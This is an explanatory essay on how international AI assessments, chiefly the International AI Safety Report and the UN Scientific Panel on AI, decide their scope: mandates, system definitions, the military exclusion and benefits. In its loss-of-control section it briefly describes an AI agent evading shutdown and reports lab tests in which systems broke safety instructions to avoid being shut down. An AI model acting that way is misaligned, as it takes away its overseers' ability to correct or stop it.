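# What International AI Assessments Should Cover: Catastrophic Risk, Present Harms and Benefits

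## International AI assessments and what their scope decides

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a document in which experts from many countries review existing research and tell governments what researchers know and where they disagree. The experts do little new research. Assessments are usually meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so one may report that a chatbot's safeguards often fail, but governments decide whether to ban the chatbot. Climate science has had a body that works roughly this way, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988. AI has several, all only a few years old, and they differ on what an assessment should cover.

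An assessment's scope is the AI systems, effects and uses that it sets out to examine. Governments define the outer limits in the mandate, the text that commissions the work, and the experts then make further choices within those limits.

### Who writes the assessments

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began in November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, agreed to support a shared scientific review. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, recalled in a UK government press release that she had commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who has chaired it since. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 and was the work of 75 experts. The first full edition, *International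 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 with more than 100.

A writing team produces early drafts, and outside specialists in each subject read them. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and no government can veto the text.

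The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, and in February 2026 appointed the 40 members the Secretary-General had picked from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. On 1 July 2026, about four months after their first meeting, they released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

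The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes assessments through its own staff and expert groups. Its expert group on AI futures contributed to a November 2024 paper that covers both possible future benefits and risks. The OECD also supplied the four scenarios that Bengio and colleagues use in the Safety Report for AI capabilities up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.

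The UK government's own papers are national, but they belong in the comparison because the same government started the Safety Report. Its technology department published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, a government research body that also houses the Safety Report's secretariat, published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That report summarizes the institute's own tests of models more than it reviews other people's research.

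### The kinds of AI and the kinds of harm

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT is a familiar example, since it can summarise a contract or write computer code. The category also includes systems that cannot hold a conversation. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology.

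Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so examples of it go out of date. In the interim edition, Bengio named GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the most advanced systems. The examples in the first full edition, eight months later, were GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Task-specific AI, which many documents call narrow AI, does one defined job. Examples include software that reads mammograms for signs of breast cancer and programs that score claims for welfare benefits.

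Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. The standard example is a biological attack in which AI supplies expertise that the attackers lack. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In their report, the UN Panel's members list the size of this danger among the questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

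Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, an AI agent (a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) might evade a shutdown and keep running where its operators cannot reach it. The United Nations report notes that researchers have seen something like the first step in laboratory tests, where systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

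Present harms are those already documented. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated, sexually explicit images or videos of real people, are a clear example, and the vast majority of their targets are women.

The Safety Report uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, and that can arise without an attacker or a malfunction. The usual example is the effect on jobs. The United Nations report cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, applying "systemic risk" to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which is closer to what others call catastrophic risk.

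These labels overlap, and treating them as separate categories causes a good deal of confusion. "Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm, and "present" describes whether it has happened yet. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so that harm is present, and a sufficiently bad attack on a power grid could also be catastrophic. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, and states explicitly that some of these have already caused documented harm.

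### Why scope matters

An assessment's scope determines what evidence its experts look for. The 2026 Safety Report lists evidence gaps in every section on a topic, and these lists are intended to guide future research. A topic without a section gets no such list. It is hard to say how closely researchers and their funders follow the lists, but a gap is easier to overlook if no assessment records it.

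Scope also affects whom the organisers recruit. The UN Panel has to cover social effects as well as technical ones, and its members include Ressa and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. Another member, the ETH Zurich computer scientist Menna El-Assady, said in UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that the task goes beyond AI as "a mathematical or algorithmic field". The Safety Report's writing group leans more towards people who measure and test advanced models, with contributors from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing power and capabilities. The group also includes economists and social scientists.

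Governments also influence the report's scope, through the mandate and through the people they nominate to its advisory panel, though they do not control the findings. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope", and IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, lists this among the panel's tasks for the 2026 edition. Most of the panel's members are government nominees.

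The scope of an assessment also affects which problems governments hear about. A ministry with its own AI specialists can check an assessment against other sources, but many ministries have none. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The report also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. For officials without specialists to consult, an assessment may be the main summary of the science that reaches them. Assessments also carry more weight because they are released before governments meet. Each edition of the Safety Report has appeared ahead of a summit of governments (Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in 2026), and the UN Panel released its findings days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

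### Out of scope is not the same as unimportant

It is tempting to read a missing topic as a verdict that the topic does not matter. The documents mostly give other reasons.

The clearest case is task-specific AI, which Bengio left out of the interim edition, citing limited time for writing. He warned in the same passage that such systems can pose significant risks, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. In the first full edition he kept the warning but dropped the point about time, explaining instead that general-purpose AI has advanced fastest and that its risks are less studied. This reasoning is about where a review adds most, and it would hold even if task-specific AI were currently doing more damage.

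The two assessments omit military AI for different reasons. The first two editions of the Safety Report left autonomous weapons to other forums. The UN Panel had no choice, because resolution 79/325 confines it to the non-military domain. This restriction covers more than autonomous weapons, since the United Nations report also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside the Panel's mandate to the extent that it concerns the military.

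Some omissions, however, reflect a judgement. The Panel's members state that they did not try to consider every opportunity and risk and concentrated on "some of the most pressing ones". They may have left out a subject that the mandate allows because they thought it less important, lacked time, or had nobody on the panel who knew the field. An outsider cannot tell which unless they give their reason.

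### The four decisions

Four decisions make up a scope, and different people can make them at different times.

1. **The wording of the mandate.** Governments choose the words that commission the work, such as "safety" or "opportunities, risks and impacts", and those words bind or at least steer the authors.
2. **The systems.** An assessment can cover all AI or only general-purpose AI, and within that it can concentrate on the frontier.
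3. **The effects.** This is the choice among catastrophic risks, present harms and systemic risks, and it settles whether job losses or the electricity use of data centres get a section.
4. **The benefits.** Authors can weigh what AI does well alongside its harms, mention it briefly, or leave it to others.

An assessment can be narrow on one scope decision and broad on another. The 2025 Safety Report covered only general-purpose AI, but its chapter on risks ranged from biological attacks to bias, privacy, copyright and the environment (the 2026 edition dropped several of these). The UN Panel's scope is almost the reverse. Its mandate covers all non-military AI, but its members made general-purpose systems the main topic of their first report. Calling an assessment "narrow" or "broad" is therefore not very informative unless readers know which decision the label refers to.

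### The parties to the dispute

One party is safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Bengio is their most prominent figure in these assessments. Another party is civil-society groups, many of which work on discrimination, privacy and corporate accountability. Two of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed drafts of the Safety Report. Individual critics are also on this side. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI in the UN Panel's report, so disputes can begin with the definition, before any risks are listed.

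Some governments want growth above all, and others want development and access to the technology. The two ministerial forewords to the 2026 Safety Report show some of this difference. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes of prosperity and opportunity, while Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, ties AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

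The companies that build the systems under review also hold much of the evidence. According to the United Nations report, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the Safety Report. These companies have a direct interest in scope because scope determines whether an assessment examines their products and whether it counts what those products do well.

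The Safety Report and the UN Panel have drawn on some of the same people. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. At least four more of the Panel's 40 members had earlier worked on the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Differences in personnel can therefore explain only part of the difference in scope.

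## How the mandates were worded

Much of the remaining difference comes from the wording of the requests for the two assessments. In November 2023 the British government asked for a review of "the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models", without mentioning benefits. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly asked for assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. It excluded military uses but did not limit the assessments to advanced systems.

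### The two Bletchley texts

The Bletchley summit produced two texts with different scopes. The better known is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to. It begins with benefits, including better public services, food security and clean energy. The signatories then acknowledge "significant risks" in areas of daily life where AI is already in use, such as housing, employment, health and justice. The issues they list as needing attention include human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, and they call all of them critically important.

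The signatories turn to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph. They define it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. This addition seems to cover specialised systems such as a model that can only design toxins. The signatories worry about deliberate misuse and about systems that escape human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

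A campaigner against biased hiring software can therefore accurately cite the third paragraph, and a researcher on biological weapons can accurately cite the fourth. But the narrow reading better fits what governments undertook to do. They left fairness, privacy and the rest to "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", while their own two-point agenda covers frontier AI risk and the research network they promised to support covers frontier AI safety. Someone determined to write a broad assessment could still have built on one phrase in the agenda, which places the shared scientific work "in the context of a wider global approach" to AI's impact on societies.

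The second text is the commission itself, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which the summit's British chair issued as a statement on 2 November. Its scope is much tighter, and it does not mention fairness, privacy or human rights. The report was to review the latest research on frontier models, a scope the chair described as "narrowly defined". It was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for more, without making policy recommendations.

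The chair's statement also gives a reason for the focus on frontier AI, which is that the report would complement the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental initiative. This division of labour is sensible if another body assesses the remaining topics. But the General Assembly did not create the UN Panel until almost two years later, and civil-society groups were already protesting that the summit neglected existing harms.

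Even so, the wording left Bengio and his writers more room than "narrowly defined" suggests. The word "risks" has no adjective, so nothing confined them to catastrophes. They used that freedom to write a wide-ranging chapter on risks in the first full edition, and to take general-purpose AI, a broader category than frontier AI, as their subject. The statement doesn't mention benefits, but it doesn't rule out covering them.

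Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told the summit that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the project (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The project resembles the panel more in method than in scope, because the panel covers all of climate change, including its effects on societies, while the Bletchley commission covered one part of AI.

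### How "opportunities, risks and impacts" entered the UN mandate

The UN wording grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states adopted in September 2024. Opportunities were in it from the first draft, dated 1 April. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) says in the opening lines of that draft that the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies both do harm. Missed use means a benefit that people could have had but did not get, as when a clinic without a radiologist never receives software that could read its X-rays. If that counts as harm, an assessment confined to the dangers of AI overlooks the harm of having too little of it. The same draft proposed a scientific panel to assess both risks and opportunities, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, a summary by a civil-society project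 on digital policy.

By the time member states adopted the Compact, the wording included "impact" as well as risk and opportunity. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised early consultations on the Panel, restates the task as "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments".

Outside experts on the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI had meanwhile arrived at a similar list. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed a scientific panel that would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties every year. The United Nations *FAQ* lists both the Compact and the advisory body's recommendations as the basis for the Panel.

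Diplomats then spent eight months turning the Compact's phrase into a resolution, with Costa Rica and Spain leading the talks. The Elements Paper of February 2025 expanded the task by adding capabilities and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The first draft of the resolution followed in March. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced the draft's main paragraphs and responded to each in turn (ICC, 2025). By June the task had shrunk back to a short list.

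| Text | What the Panel would assess | Further tasks or limits |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the Compact, April 2024 | Risks and opportunities | |
| Compact as adopted, September 2024 | Impacts, risks and opportunities | Draw on existing initiatives and research networks |
| Elements Paper, February 2025 | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks | Early warnings; new research on capacity-building gaps |
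| First draft of the resolution, March 2025 | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Identify capacity-building gaps and "model biases" |
| Second revision, June 2025, and all later versions | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Existing research only; thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |

The drafts are unsigned, so it is harder to establish who asked for which words. The most specific evidence about the changes to the Panel's task is the response from ICC, a lobby group. ICC wanted a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research, asked what "model biases" meant, and suggested wording about "other challenges and proposed solutions". It also wanted the Panel to highlight existing efforts as well as gaps. The later text partly matches these requests, since "model biases" was removed and the Panel's task became the synthesis of existing research.

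That does not show that negotiators cut the words because of ICC. ICC's proposed wording kept "capabilities", which negotiators also dropped. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, a page of official dates, lists eight readings between the first draft and the second revision, so governments had many chances to cut words for their own reasons. They were also shortening the text overall. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the June version had fewer details on the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that the resolution created.

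The best evidence of governments' priorities is what they said on the day of adoption. The Group of 77 (2025), which negotiates for developing countries and spoke together with China, described "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" as first among its core priorities. The drafts are consistent with this. The UN General Assembly's second revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) listed the subject only as "capacity gaps" among the topics for the Global Dialogue. Three weeks later, the third revision (2025) expanded the item to cover access to AI applications, computing power and skills in developing countries, and added a separate paragraph on the work of UN agencies in this area. The European Union put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable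 Representation*.

Most of the Group of 77's gains are outside the sentence that defines what the Panel assesses. In the adopted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), that sentence is short, while the Dialogue has a much longer list of topics. The list includes human rights, transparency, open-source software and the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI. In its statement at the adoption, the Group of 77 described the Panel and the Dialogue together as taking those six kinds of implications into full consideration. This goes further than the resolution's wording, but the Panel would hardly exceed its mandate by covering all six, because the word "impacts" in that mandate is broad enough to include them.

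### What the UN wording lets in

The resolution does not define AI or mention frontier or general-purpose systems. It applies equally to a chatbot and to a program that scores welfare claims. The Panel's members had to write their own definition, and Salvaggio has already objected to it.

"Opportunities" and "risks" refer to things that may happen. "Impacts" adds effects that have already happened, whether good or bad. An assessment of risks alone could concentrate on future attacks and treat deepfakes as background. Because the mandate includes "impacts", an assessment can cover documented harms to women and children, measured changes in employment and earlier detection of breast cancer without special justification. The resolution does not specify how much space each of the three should get.

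Some governments have tried to settle that afterwards. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, India's representative asked for "strict adherence" to the agreed mandate and scope. The representative also argued that risks should not become the Panel's sole focus, and that it should devote "equal attention" to how developing countries can benefit, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. The resolution does mention opportunities alongside risks, but the word "equal" is India's, so India was asking for a particular reading of the text as well as strict adherence to it. Where the resolution uses "balance", it refers to geography and gender in the choice of members. The Panel's members added the promise of a "balanced" analysis themselves.

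Both mandates restrict the experts to existing research. This keeps them from running studies that would take years, but it also means that a problem within scope can get little space because few people have studied it. The European Union's representative raised this at the same briefing, asking how the Panel captures effects in developing countries, where data are scarcer. Bengio conceded the general point, telling the delegates that studies take months or years and that some of the evidence they would like to find in the report "doesn't exist yet".

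The words that negotiators deleted seem to have made less difference. "Capabilities" is not in the adopted mandate, but the opening page of the United Nations report describes it as an assessment of AI's capabilities as well as its opportunities and risks. Its first working group covers advances in AI science and where they may lead. "Model biases" was also deleted, but the report still discusses how training on a few large data sets can favour dominant languages and perspectives. A broad phrase such as "risks and impacts" can cover most of what a longer list would have named, so the deletions did little to restrict the Panel, whereas an explicit exclusion is harder to avoid.

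### The military exclusion

The UN mandate has one such exclusion, for military AI, and negotiators tightened it in stages. In the second revision, of 4 June 2025, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact, so someone could have argued that the Panel was free to go further than the Compact, which had called for it. On 24 June the drafters applied the phrase to the resolution, with wording that it "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. This still left some doubt about what the Panel could discuss in its reports. The drafters removed that doubt on 17 July in the UN General Assembly's fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), under which the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are "limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted this wording in August.

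The clause is in the preamble. In UN resolutions the preamble normally gives background and the numbered paragraphs contain the decisions, and the numbered paragraph on the Panel's assessments makes no exception for military AI. A lawyer might therefore argue that the limit is a guide to interpretation and not a strict prohibition. The Panel has not made that argument, and its members apply the limit to military chemical and biological misuse as well as to autonomous weapons.

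Neither the drafts nor the Group of 77's statement at the adoption gives a reason for the limit. The most straightforward explanation is that states discuss military AI elsewhere, so excluding it avoids duplication. In December 2024 the General Assembly had adopted a separate resolution, 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. Under a clause that mirrors the later one, that resolution "does not cover" AI in the civilian domain. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes several efforts on the military side, including talks on autonomous weapons, a first report by the Secretary-General on military AI, and informal exchanges among states planned for 2026. It places the UN Panel among efforts on civilian AI.

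There are also practical arguments for excluding military AI. Armed forces keep much of the relevant evidence secret, so a panel confined to published research would have an incomplete record to review. The exclusion may also have made consensus easier, since governments with military AI programmes had less reason to object to a body that could not examine them, but this is a guess about motives that no draft or statement at the adoption confirms.

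The objections are mainly about whether anyone can separate civilian from military AI. The same general-purpose model can write software for a hospital or an army. A hospital network can fail in the same way whether the attackers are criminals or soldiers, and investigators may not know which they were for months. If the Panel has to identify the attacker before deciding whether an incident is in scope, it may have to leave out some of the most informative cases.

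Biological misuse shows the problem more clearly. How much an AI system helps someone make a dangerous pathogen depends on the system and on the person's skills and equipment, not on whether they are in the military. But that distinction matters under the mandate. In their executive summary, the Panel's members warn about "novice private actors" who might use AI maliciously in biotechnology. At the June briefing, the European Union proposed a thematic brief on malicious use "by non-state actors". Neither explained the choice of words, but both phrases fit within the mandate's limit. They also leave out state weapons programmes, which have more money and expertise than a novice has.

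The other forums also probably do not fully make up for the omission. SIPRI reports that many conversations about AI and international security have remained exploratory, and they are mostly exchanges among diplomats. Ressa described the UN Panel to the Assembly as the world's first standing independent scientific body on AI. A government without its own military researchers can get a summary of the science on chatbots and jobs from the Panel, but it has to look elsewhere for one on autonomous targeting.

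The exclusion leaves non-military security within the mandate. Police and border agencies are not military, so the Panel can still assess their use of facial recognition. It can also assess fraud and criminal hacking, and one of its seven working groups covers security. Intelligence agencies are harder to classify, because some countries run them as civilian bodies and others as part of the armed forces.

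The Bletchley texts contain no military clause. The early Safety Reports left autonomous weapons to other forums by choice, and a later edition could cover them without asking governments to rewrite anything. The UN Panel would need a new decision from the General Assembly to do the same.

### Who fills in what the mandate leaves open

Even a strict mandate leaves most of an assessment's topics undecided. The British government chose the Safety Report's chair, and the commissioning statement gave the Expert Advisory Panel of government representatives an advisory role. The statement contains nothing about who would choose the topics.

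In practice the advisory panel took part in that choice. Bengio's remark that the panel "initially" shaped the scope suggests that governments had most influence before the drafting began. We can't tell from the remark which topics a government asked to add or drop. We also can't infer much about governments' influence from their formal right to advise, because a chair who needs them to read and use his report has good reason to listen to them.

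The UN arrangement gives the experts more explicit freedom. The Panel's members exercised "full discretion" over what went into their report, according to the United Nations text. Bengio described to the Assembly how they used this discretion. The members chose the themes of the seven working groups together, looking for the most pressing questions on which governments could cooperate, and then ranked the groups they wanted to join. They settled much of the report's structure and scope at a meeting in Madrid in April 2026, less than three months before the deadline. After that, a smaller editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group handled urgent decisions.

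The seven broad themes are AI science; applications in health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; child safety; and the management of AI. It would be difficult to derive this list from "opportunities, risks and impacts". A different 40 people could have given the environment its own theme, or put children's rights under human rights, and still have followed the resolution.

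Their procedure also affected the content. No single member could block the report, and anyone who disagreed strongly could have their dissent recorded at the end, though nobody did. But the members sought consensus, and Ressa told the Assembly that this pushes a text towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A subject can therefore be within the mandate and on the Panel's list and still be covered less fully than many members wanted.

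Governments can influence the choice of topics in several ways. The Assembly appoints the members for three-year terms. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the first appointments went to a recorded vote at the request of the United States. The co-chairs must also hear governments' views in person up to twice a year, though the Panel does not have to adopt the topics governments suggest. At the first of these meetings, the European Union proposed thematic briefs on nine subjects, including the environment, education, labour markets and children. Ressa replied with a list of topics that the Panel had already discussed. Both lists included the environment and child safety, but hers also included AI in space, in the courts and in financial markets, and did not mention labour markets or education.

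The experts can also cite the mandate when they refuse a request. At the same meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including some for developing countries. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations and would soon become politicized if it did. India had just warned against policy prescription, so its position conflicted with Uruguay's request, and the wording of the resolution settled the matter.

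Money is a less visible constraint. The resolution provides for a secretariat "within existing resources" and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose. Bengio told the delegates that more meetings like the one in Madrid would be vital and asked them for funds. A panel that can afford fewer meetings will probably cover fewer subjects, even if its mandate allows more.

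Governments can also change the mandate. The resolution lets the Assembly consider whether to continue the terms of reference when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. By then the Panel should have published its first full annual report, which delegations can draw on when they debate the three words and the military limit.

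## Which AI systems are covered: general-purpose AI or all AI

The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, whereas the UN Panel may examine any AI that isn't military. The Panel can therefore study a program that scores welfare claims, but such a program usually falls outside the Safety Report. In less obvious cases, whether the Safety Report covers a product can depend on a technical fact that its users never see.

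### How the Safety Report draws the line

The definition distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained mathematical core of a product, such as GPT-4. A system is the whole product, such as the ChatGPT app, which combines a model with other parts like a user interface. In the first full edition, Bengio counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system counts as general-purpose if it runs on such a model.

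A model still counts as general-purpose if someone has adapted it mainly to a narrow set of tasks, for example by training it further on a small dataset (fine-tuning), writing instructions for it, or building it into a larger system. If a city restricts a language model to questions about parking fines, the result is a general-purpose system under this definition, which depends more on what a product contains than on what it does. Bengio reached much the same result in the interim edition by counting systems that run on specialised models derived from general-purpose ones.

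A model can perform "a wide variety" of tasks without covering every subject. One that handles only text can qualify as general-purpose AI, and so can one that works only within structural biology, if its tasks there are distinct enough. Bengio doesn't say how many tasks are enough, and a minimum would be hard to set.

The 2024 and 2025 editions also concentrate on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the day, and Bengio and colleagues kept that focus in 2026. This capability threshold is fairly easy to apply to chatbots, because researchers can give them all the same exams. But the 2025 edition's examples include AlphaFold 3, which makes predictions about molecules, alongside GPT-4o, and no common scale ranks the two. The threshold can also exclude small models that are very good at one harmful task. The United Nations report cites research in which small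 open-source models, after fine-tuning, matched frontier models at persuasion.

In the introductions to the first two editions, Bengio excludes narrow AI and gives medicine, advertising and banking as typical fields for it. In the same passage, he warns of biased hiring and other harms from narrow AI. By 2025, his reasons for excluding it were the speed of progress in general-purpose AI and the lack of research on the risks of general-purpose AI.

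Both editions still draw on evidence about narrow AI, so the exclusion isn't total. In the interim edition's summary, Bengio calls bias in AI generally a well-evidenced problem and adds that it remains unsolved for general-purpose AI "too". The editions can therefore include findings about older software as background to a question about newer software.

After mentioning autonomous weapons, Bengio writes that other forums cover "such topics", which could mean weapons alone or everything in the paragraph, including hiring software. If he means everything, it would help to know which forum reviews hiring software, but he doesn't name one.

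He also left the scope of future reports open. Bengio and colleagues kept general-purpose AI as the subject in 2026, but their introduction has no passage on narrow AI. Someone who starts with that edition won't see the earlier list of what is excluded.

### Four boundary cases

None of the three introductions mentions welfare scoring or police face recognition. These uses are in scope only because they fit the definition. All four systems below fall within the UN Panel's mandate unless an army is using them.

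| System | Within the Safety Report's scope? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-fraud scoring model | Out | A general-purpose model produces the score |
| Face recognition used by police | Out | The vendor adapted it from a broad vision model |
| Specialised biological design tool | Unclear | How many distinct tasks it can perform |
| Chatbot adapted for medical triage | In | The model inside may be far from the frontier |

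A typical fraud-scoring model learns from past claims and scores new ones, and officials investigate the claims with high scores. An assessment limited to general-purpose AI would exclude this model because scoring claims is all it does. If the agency instead had a language model read each claimant's file and produce the same kind of score, the assessment would cover the system because it runs on a general-purpose model. The claimant may notice no difference, since the same office sends the same letter and stops the same payment.

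Face-recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in a database. Police can use it to look for a missing child or to identify people at a protest, but it performs the same task each time, so it is outside the scope. The answer is less certain if the vendor adapted the software from a large vision model that can also describe scenes and read signs. Under the 2025 wording, the adapted model would still count as general-purpose.

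Biological models are the hardest to classify. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and similar models as general-purpose AI because a model trained to predict the structure of proteins can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind to them, and design cyclic peptides (short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids). A tool that can design only one class of toxin would not qualify, even though it might worry a biosecurity official more than AlphaFold does. Many tools fall somewhere between these two.

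The short definition in the 2026 edition makes the question harder because it contrasts general-purpose AI with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". AlphaFold 3 is plainly specialised for a domain, so the explanation about proteins seems to be an exception to the definition. The exception is sensible, because a discussion of AI and biological weapons would be incomplete without biological models, but it means that readers cannot classify biological tools from the definition alone.

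A triage chatbot asks about symptoms and suggests whether to see a doctor. An assessment of general-purpose AI would cover the chatbot if a company made it by fine-tuning or instructing a language model, however narrow its job. It would not cover an older triage program that works through a fixed list of questions. A hospital may prefer a chatbot built on a small model that runs on its own computers. That chatbot would meet the definition of general-purpose AI but still get little attention from writers who concentrate on the most capable systems.

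### The case for the restriction

One argument is that a report on all AI would be unmanageable. To assess hiring software, self-driving cars and programs that recommend treatments, a team would need experts in employment, road safety and medicine, and the three bodies of evidence have little in common. General-purpose systems share much more, because they rely on the same basic method, deep learning, and a few companies build the leading ones. The United Nations report cites a count of 107 notable AI models worldwide for 2025, 94 of them from the United States and China. A team can keep track of that many, and a finding about how easily users get around a model's safeguards may apply to every product that contains the model.

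Restricting an assessment to general-purpose AI reduces the number of systems it covers, but not necessarily the number of uses. Bengio points out that one general-purpose system may give medical advice, analyse code for vulnerabilities and generate photos, and he gives this breadth as a reason why its risks are so hard to anticipate. An assessment limited to such systems still has to cover medicine, crime and employment. In practice, the restriction makes the technology manageable to describe, but it helps much less with describing the effects.

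Bengio argues for focusing on general-purpose AI because it is new. In 2019 the most advanced language model could not always count to ten, and five years later its successors scored highly on university entrance exams. Academic cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. Reviews written before such changes help little, so a new review of general-purpose AI adds more than a new review of an older technology would.

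But the novelty of general-purpose AI is a better reason to do new research on it than to choose it for a review, because reviewers have little to summarise where few studies exist. A ministry about to buy hiring software may also be unaware of results that specialists have known for years. There are probably many such ministries, since fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations report. The argument has also weakened with time, because "less studied" described the literature of 2024 and researchers have published a great deal on general-purpose AI since then.

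The remaining argument is that task-specific AI already has regulators. If a program does only one task, an agency can define good performance and test for it before anyone uses the program. The United Nations report makes a similar argument, saying that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI, and that task-specific diagnostic tools fit within existing medical regulation.

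This is plausible, but the works they cite are an odd match for it: Rotz and colleagues' 2019 review of the politics of farming technology, Afshar and colleagues' trial of ambient AI and the well-being of health workers, and Chen and colleagues' study of how language models perform in diagnosis and triage. None of the titles is about medical regulation, and the study of language models is about the wrong kind of AI.

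A better form of the argument is that general-purpose chatbots fall outside sector rules. One in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, as the Panel's members note, so people are using general products for medical questions whether or not a medical regulator has examined those products. That is a good reason to give general-purpose systems extra attention.

It is a weaker reason to leave out the rest. The members also warn that many AI systems used for decisions about individuals lack transparency, which makes it hard for people to hold anyone accountable or obtain a remedy. They found more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, but rarely any measurements of whether these work in practice. A government with rules for welfare software may still want to know whether those rules prevent wrongful accusations, and an assessment could help it find out.

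### The case against it

Much of the documented discrimination by AI comes from task-specific systems. The research on discrimination and accountability that the Panel's members cite includes work by Raghavan and colleagues (2020) on hiring algorithms, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) on consumer lending, and Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) on predictive policing. These studies all predate ChatGPT and concern software built for one kind of decision. An assessment that excludes such software would omit some of the best evidence of what AI has done to people so far.

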